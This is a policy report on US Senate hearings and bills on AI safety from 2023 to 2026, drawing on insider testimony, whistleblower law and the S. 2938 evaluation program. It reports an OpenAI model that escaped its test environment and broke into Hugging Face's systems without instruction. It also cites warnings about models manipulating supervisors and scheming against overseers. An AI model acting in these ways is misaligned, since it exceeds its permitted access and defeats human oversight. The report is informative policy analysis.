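Toner began by contrasting how people inside and outside the companies talk about AGI. In Washington, many people treated it as science fiction or marketing. Toner (2024) wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that inside the leading companies it was "an entirely serious goal." Many of the people involved thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also believed they might not be able to control the result. These were other people's forecasts, which she knew from her years on the board and her industry contacts. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard control would be.

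Her case for regulation, which did not depend on a date, was that companies could not govern themselves. She gave three reasons. Nobody had an agreed method for measuring a model's capabilities or risks. The techniques for controlling how models behave were improvised and, she thought, unlikely to keep working as the models improved. And companies were under enormous pressure to beat their rivals to market and raise billions of dollars. Without a clear safety standard, a company in this position tends to do only as much safety work as its launch date allows. "Imagine if rocket launches were planned the same way," she wrote.

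She used the same facts to answer companies that said it was too early to regulate because the science was immature. She argued that they had already released products to hundreds of millions of people despite that immaturity.

Blumenthal asked Toner what she had seen on OpenAI's board that taught her how fragile internal guardrails were. Toner, who was still bound by confidentiality, gave two examples that were already public. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board, and Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI later launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and people inside OpenAI complained that the company had not been able to fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner was a director during the India release, but she had left before the GPT-4o launch and could only repeat what others had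 reported about it.

Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 promise of extensive testing, outside experts and independent audits, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. "The question is how much is enough?" she continued, adding that it also mattered who decides and under what incentives. A safety team might help design a product from the start or receive the finished product two weeks before the launch, and Altman's description would fit both. This was probably the most useful answer of the hearing. Toner had strong reason to call Altman a liar, but she instead explained how his statement could be true and still give senators little information about the company's safety work.

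Toner recommended six measures:

- Developers of high-stakes systems should disclose their training data, test results, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents.
- Government should pay for research on measuring AI and making it safe.
- Some systems should undergo outside audits, with a federal authority to license the auditors.
- Employees should have legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.
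- Federal agencies should hire more technical staff, through a faster process.
- Congress should clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

She praised the senators' 2023 framework, but her own list did not include a license for models. The audits she wanted instead would be limited by a problem she had described herself, the lack of agreed measurements. Without these, an auditor could confirm that a company had run the tests it claimed to run, but not that a model that passed them was safe. Hawley would still have learned more from such an audit than he did from Altman's statement.

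She also rejected the argument that regulation would give China the lead in AI. She said China was already regulating its own AI companies heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and American chip controls. She did not think it was about to overtake the United States. She told Blumenthal that regulation can encourage innovation, giving the example of banks that developed better card security after regulators made them pay for credit card fraud.

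Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years. The most serious part of *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) concerned security. For long periods, he wrote, weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt safeguards that would slow its researchers. This weakens the case for licensing even for models that stay on their owners' servers, since someone could steal them.

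He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing quickly ahead of testing rigorously. He said the company would promise customers a date and only then decide how much safety work to do, with office politics affecting the decision. His account supports Toner's more general claim, though he gave the senators no documents or named examples to check. He did credit OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

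Saunders said AGI could plausibly arrive "in as little as three years." His main evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He had spent years in high school training for an international programming competition, and he said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. But by OpenAI's own account, a version of o1 reached the gold-medal score only when it could submit 10,000 attempts at each problem. Under the contest's limit of 50, it finished near the middle of the field. Saunders also noted that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which no earlier OpenAI system could do.

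When Blumenthal asked for predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 percent or more, but said it would probably take longer. His forecast will therefore not be wrong just because nothing of the kind has appeared by September 2027. On November 20, 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, on an easier set of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software, so this is not yet AGI by OpenAI's definition, but Saunders's timetable looks far more plausible than it did when he gave it.

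Saunders wrote that he resigned because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He said Leike's team had to work out its methods as it went, and its leaders left after struggling to get the resources they needed. He wanted outside testing before and after release, with shared results, and he supported the independent oversight body in the senators' framework. He told Blumenthal that Congress should set the requirements in advance and apply them only when tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level. Otherwise the company and the government would argue about the rules after the company had spent billions of dollars on the model.

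The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its board's safety committee would become independent of management, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and would have the power to delay releases. Saunders had expected something like this. "OpenAI will say that they are improving," he wrote, but he and other former employees doubted that the company would be ready in time. The power to delay a release answered part of his complaint about testing. But the committee was still part of the board, and November 2023 had shown how little power OpenAI's board had when staff and investors opposed it.

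### Mitchell and Harris on the rest of the industry

Mitchell's concern began in 2015, when she was a researcher at Microsoft. She gave an image-description system pictures of an explosion at an English oil depot that had injured dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. It had learned from online photo captions, which are mostly cheerful. She moved to Google in 2016 and founded an ethical AI team there. In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) recalled that Google rewarded employees with promotions and raises for launching things, which made it hard to get anyone to think about foreseeable harm. So she and her colleagues invented something they could launch, the model card, which is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards have since become common in the industry.

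Mitchell wanted the law to require documentation at each stage of development:

| Stage | What the company would document or analyze |
|---|---|
| Before development | Earlier research, foreseeable harms, and what the public needs from the system |
| Data preparation | What the training data contains, and whether the people who made it consented |
| Training and evaluation | How the data affects the model's behavior, and how well the model works for each group and use |
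| Deployment | Intended uses, limits and risks, in language that ordinary users understand |

She proposed that companies use a grid to analyze harms. A company would list the people who use a system and the people it affects, both intended and unintended, then consider each group in settings the company had planned for and settings it had not. It would also choose measurements that suit the system's use. A cancer test that misses few tumors may be better than one that raises few false alarms, and a single "accuracy" score can hide the difference. Companies could show confidential material to accredited auditors without publishing it.

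She thought legislators should specify what a company must demonstrate, such as equal performance across groups, and let its engineers choose the method. Banning a method, such as inferring people's gender, might prevent a company from checking whether its model discriminates against women. Her approach is a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing technology, and it would have given the senators' framework some of the content it lacked. But the framework would have required licenses for "general-purpose" models, and she called "general purpose" a myth, a label that developers use when they have not said which tasks a system is for.

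Mitchell believed that the same research would address both present harms and existential risk. A model trained on bomb-making instructions can probably reproduce them, so a company that knows its training data can predict much of what its model will do. She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things with no counterpart in their data. Saunders worried about that possibility. He expected systems that learn from rewards to find new ways to manipulate their supervisors, which an inventory of the data might not reveal. Mitchell's approach works best for harms that were already common in 2024, such as abusive images and discrimination.

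David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on teams that dealt with election interference and responsible AI. He told the senators that neither team still existed. An acquaintance at Facebook had once told Harris that he avoided such work himself because "you can never show impact" when success means that nothing happens. Mitchell had noticed the same thing at Google, where nobody was promoted for preventing a bad headline.

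Harris's main example of a failed voluntary measure also came from Facebook. In 2018 the company decided to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok filled the gap, he said, and Facebook and Instagram were now promoting the same kind of video to win their users back. TikTok surely succeeded for other reasons too, but the example shows why a company might prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. Harris said he had seen very little clear progress on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023.

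He also described a joke that he said had circulated in at least two of the largest technology companies. In the joke, regulators are a bear chasing the companies, and the bear will eat the slowest one, so a company only needs to do slightly better on safety than its worst competitor.

Since leaving Meta, Harris had helped draft AI bills in California and had watched lobbyists try to weaken them. He said that nearly every chief executive of a major AI company publicly asked for regulation, while lobbyists for the companies or their trade groups privately asked legislators to replace "shall" with "may," sometimes at the last moment, which would make requirements optional. He did not say which company had asked for which change, so the senators could not check the accusation against any particular company. His account is consistent with OpenAI's request in Brussels for narrower rules on its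 existing products.

When Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hurt innovation, Harris said that the executives' own requests for rules suggested it would not. This conclusion was weaker because it overlooked the worry about regulatory capture that senators had raised at Altman's hearing.

Harris supported licensing, liability for AI companies and hard-to-remove labels on AI-generated content, and he wanted no exemption for open-weight models. He also told the senators that they did not have to decide whether AGI was near. His colleague Stuart Russell had invited him to conferences full of researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and he found that they wanted almost the same policies as he did, for different reasons. The two groups' priorities do overlap on liability and audits, but a senator with limited time and money would still have had to choose between testing for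 bioweapons and testing for bias.

### Protection for whistleblowers

All four witnesses had left their positions before they testified, and someone still employed at an AI company would have taken a greater risk. Laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. Toner pointed out that many worrying practices at AI companies were not illegal, so an employee would have to guess, for example, whether a concern was enough of a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them. A federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it does not cover private-sector workers.

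Sayidali and colleagues gave the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

On May 15, 2025, Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who by then chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to close the gap. Its original cosponsors were Hawley, Blackburn and three Democrats: Coons, Klobuchar and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of three things:

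- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's security closely fits the last of these. His broader fear, that the company would not be ready for AGI, might not be specific enough to qualify.

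An employee could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager with the authority to act. If the employer retaliated, the employee would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary had not decided within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury trial. An employee who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the case into private arbitration first.

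Mitchell had warned the subcommittee that a company could easily fire a whistleblower and give another reason. The bill addresses this by borrowing the burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. The employee must show only that the report contributed to the decision, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Sayidali and colleagues described a case where this could matter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied.

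Grassley's bill would not do everything the insiders had asked for. It would not protect people who go to the press, which the open letter's signers wanted when no adequate channel exists. It also would not create the office Saunders and Mitchell wanted, where an employee could ask an expert what to do before taking a risk. A company could probably still use a non-disparagement agreement to stop a former employee from criticizing it in public, but not from reporting a danger to Congress.

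The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. In June 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chair in support. A year later, Legisletter's page for the bill, *S. 1792*, still showed no action after the referral. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment had not become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still debating the defense bill's contents.

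By then California had passed SB 53, its 2025 AI safety law, which forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer in another department who stumbled on a serious flaw, as Saunders said hundreds at OpenAI could have done, might get no protection.

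## Single-subject hearings and bills, 2023 to 2026

Blumenthal, Hawley and their colleagues proposed parts of the two senators' framework, along with some new ideas, in separate bills rather than a single one. They often used a hearing to make the case for a bill.

| Hearing | Subcommittee | Related bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI, May 2023 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act |
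| Journalism, January 2024 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Journalism Competition and Preservation Act |
| Election deepfakes, April 2024 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act |
| Pirated works, July 2025 | Crime and Counterterrorism | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act |
| Chatbots and children, September 2025 | Crime and Counterterrorism | AI LEAD Act, GUARD Act |
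| Rogue AI agents, September 2026 | Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census | Hawley and Murphy's liability bill |

### Section 230, journalism and elections

Hawley said in May 2023 that Congress could easily settle whether Section 230 protected AI companies. That June, he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which was only a few paragraphs long. It would have removed Section 230's protection in any lawsuit or criminal case over conduct involving an online service's "use or provision" of generative AI, but kept the separate protection for taking down objectionable material in good faith.

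The bill would have removed a defense without creating a right to sue. A person harmed by a chatbot's false medical advice would still have needed a claim under existing law, so the bill offered less than the private right of action Hawley had described to Altman. It was also arguably too broad, because a social network that used AI to translate or summarize a user's post might have lost its protection for the post itself.

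In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, arguing that the bill could set back American AI development and needed more deliberation. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

At the journalism hearing, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies need a license to train on publishers' work. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, disagreed. He thought reading and learning from published work was fair use, which copyright law permits without payment, and that journalists also depended on it. Klobuchar's Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have let news outlets bargain jointly with the big platforms, had cleared the Judiciary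 Committee but never became law. Bargaining rights would help Condé Nast more than a freelance writer, and Hawley asked why payment should stop at publishers, an idea he returned to in 2025.

The deepfake hearing came three months after New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. David Scanlan, the state's top election official, testified about the calls. The other witnesses ran companies that make or detect synthetic media. Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning, favored watermarks that the software adds when it creates a recording. Ben Colman of Reality Defender, which sells detection tools, put more weight on having platforms check what people upload. Each recommended something close to his own product, but Colman had the better argument about deliberate fraud, since someone trying to deceive voters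 can choose software that adds no watermark.

Klobuchar and Hawley's election bill would have banned knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated recordings or images of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news. The Senate Rules Committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate did not pass it. The bill also faced a constitutional problem because American courts protect even false political speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a comparable California law on those grounds.

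### Copyright and chatbots, 2025

Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2024, and the subcommittee chairs changed in January 2025. Blackburn became chair of the privacy and technology subcommittee, with Klobuchar as ranking member. In May 2025 they held a hearing on deepfakes in support of the NO FAKES Act, a bill they had both sponsored that would give people a legal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness. The bill matched an earlier concern of Blackburn's, who had pressed Altman about songwriters in 2023. Hawley took over the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee and continued his AI hearings there, and Blumenthal remained his usual partner on bills.

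In July 2025 Hawley held a hearing on AI companies that had trained their models on pirated books. The novelist David Baldacci and Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, described the companies' conduct as theft. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought that training could be fair use and that Congress should let the courts decide. In June a federal judge had ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement supported both Hawley's complaint about piracy and Lee's view that existing law could deal with it.

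Five days after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without their express prior consent, and it would bar companies from hiding that consent in their terms of service. This was much closer to the private right of action that Hawley had wanted in 2023. The bill would also cover more than piracy, because a company that had lawfully bought a book would still need its author's permission to train on it.

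Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at the chatbot hearing in September 2025 about the suicides of their teenage sons. Garcia's son, who was 14, had died after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions. Raine said that his 16-year-old son, Adam, had begun using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about suicide, and that it had encouraged him. Both families were suing, and no court had yet tested their accounts at trial. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit that November, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Altman had allowed for this defense in his 2023 written answers to the subcommittee, where he proposed asking whether a user had worked around a developer's safeguards.

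Two bills followed. The AI LEAD Act, by Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over a defective design or missing warning, as they can with a car. The GUARD Act, by Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not human. To enforce the ban, companies would have to verify every user's age, which would mean collecting identifying information from adults too. The day after the senators introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers on the day of the hearing. The lawsuits surely contributed, but public pressure had brought about some of the bills' intended changes within weeks.

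None of these 2025 bills had become law by the fall of 2026.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which focused on the most capable models, the main concern of their 2023 framework. The bill would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would therefore cover developers who publish open-weight models and some of the people who later modify them, two groups the framework had not mentioned.

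The computing-power threshold in S. 2938 is easy to check, and the framework had no threshold. But the framework's example of a model that should need a license was GPT-4, and outside estimates put the computing power used to train it at about a fifth of the threshold. Altman had warned in 2023 that the government would have to keep adjusting such a number as algorithms improved. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution that became law, so a more efficient model could stay outside the program for years.

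The Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Its testers would attack each model as skilled criminals or spies might and estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident." The senators' list of such incidents includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labor markets.

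The definitions are uneven. One definition of loss of control includes an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover many ordinary software errors. Damage to the labor market is a real concern, but it depends on how thousands of employers use a model, so a team of testers could hardly measure it in a laboratory.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. They would receive a report on the risks the testers found. A developer that refused to take part or hand over the materials could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The senators set no rules for protecting the government's copies of the weights, although Saunders had told them a year earlier how easily an insider might have stolen OpenAI's.

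Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and on whether to create a new agency. It would update the plan every year. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

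S. 2938 differs from the framework mainly in who decides whether a company may release a model. In 2023 the senators wanted an independent body to grant licenses, and it could presumably have refused one. Under the bill the company would decide, and if it had joined the program and supplied what the department asked for, no official could stop it from releasing a model that had done badly in every test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit models for testing before release. That is a fair reading, but the text does not require the tests to be finished or passed by then.

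In practice the department might have more power than this suggests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its information demands and penalties, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation. The senators did not define "participate," so a determined secretary could perhaps hold up a release by asking for more material. The *Review* also noted that the bill provides no new money, which would limit how thoroughly the department could test anything.

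Dropping the license was defensible because Altman, Amodei and Toner had all told the subcommittee that there were no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, a licensing body would have had to guess which models were dangerous. Under S. 2938, the government would develop the tests first and consider licenses once there was evidence, though a dangerous model could appear in the meantime.

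MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at accountability. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, who had blocked the Section 230 bill.

### Rogue agents and the demand for a vote, September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Several senators pointed out in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that nobody had instructed the models to do this. On September 10 Hawley opened an investigation. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI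 and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938. They argued that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had ended any doubt about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

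The Hugging Face break-in was strong evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the bill's restriction on deployment. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody, and the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a ban on deployment would not have prevented it. The duty to take part in the program could begin earlier, when a company takes steps to start a training run, and government testers might have found the danger if they had seen the model in time.

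The government was already reviewing some models before release, under a voluntary arrangement set up by executive order. Democratic senators complained in August that its standards were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Hawley was less critical, telling reporters he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it."

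President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed new restrictions. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported Johnson's view that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

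Johnson's argument about China would be a good one against a moratorium, but S. 2938 would let companies keep training their models while the department tested them. Trump was partly right about existing powers. In June the Commerce Department had used a rarely invoked authority to restrict Anthropic, as the senators noted in the letter Schiff's office published. They objected that nobody could predict when or why the administration would act, and relying on a president's good judgment does not solve that problem.

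The bill also had competitors. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed that the largest developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and that states be barred from regulating AI development for three years. A Senate draft went further than S. 2938 in one respect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give the government the power over releases that Hawley and Blumenthal had dropped, and would override state laws. Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill that month, probably the same one, but their talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

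That day Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." On September 30 Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents before a third subcommittee, a Homeland Security panel responsible for disaster management. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings are no substitute for the public, sworn testimony Altman gave senators in 2023.

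Hawley argued that AI agents are products and that whoever makes one recklessly should pay if it shuts down a hospital or a bank. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to apply criminal hacking laws to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which suits human defendants better than software. He recommended strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Victims would find this standard far easier to meet than Hawley's, since proving recklessness usually means showing that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Strict liability would also make a careful company pay for accidents it could not have foreseen.

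Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. His proposal fits the Hugging Face case better than any rule about release. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 at the hearing, and other Democrats also wanted mandatory standards. The Republicans were less willing to require them. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked about requiring companies to report incidents.

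### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that they will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027.

In a November 19 letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee on AI, a temporary Senate panel with its own staff and powers. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the job, instead proposed a joint committee with members from both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen also wanted mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers, two subjects on which Hawley and Blumenthal already had bills. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation but did not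 commit him to a new committee. A single panel might end the practice of holding AI hearings in whichever committee or subcommittee an interested senator chairs. But the existing committees would probably keep control over bills, and Commerce would still matter most for S. 2938.

Both leaders of the privacy and technology subcommittee are leaving the Senate to become governors. Blackburn won in Tennessee (Skinner 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*), and Klobuchar won in Minnesota. By early December, Democrats had not announced who would chair the subcommittee. Jenner & Block, in *Democrats Flip the Senate*, expected Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island to chair the full Judiciary Committee. Hawley will lose his chairmanships when Democrats take the majority.

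As chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Blumenthal will have a stronger position than he had in 2023. Under the rules in force in 2026, the subcommittee's chair can issue a subpoena alone after notifying the ranking member, while the Judiciary Committee generally needs the ranking member's agreement or a vote. Blumenthal could therefore compel a witness like Altman to appear. *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026), from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes his first letters as incoming chair. Some went to technology companies that had donated to Trump's White House ballroom, and Blumenthal wanted to know whether they had sought favors in return. The letters did not concern AI safety.

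Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and Hawley and Blumenthal would then have to reintroduce S. 2938. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even with the 56 seats that Hickenlooper thought possible, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. The president, who had called the danger a hoax, would also have to sign the bill.
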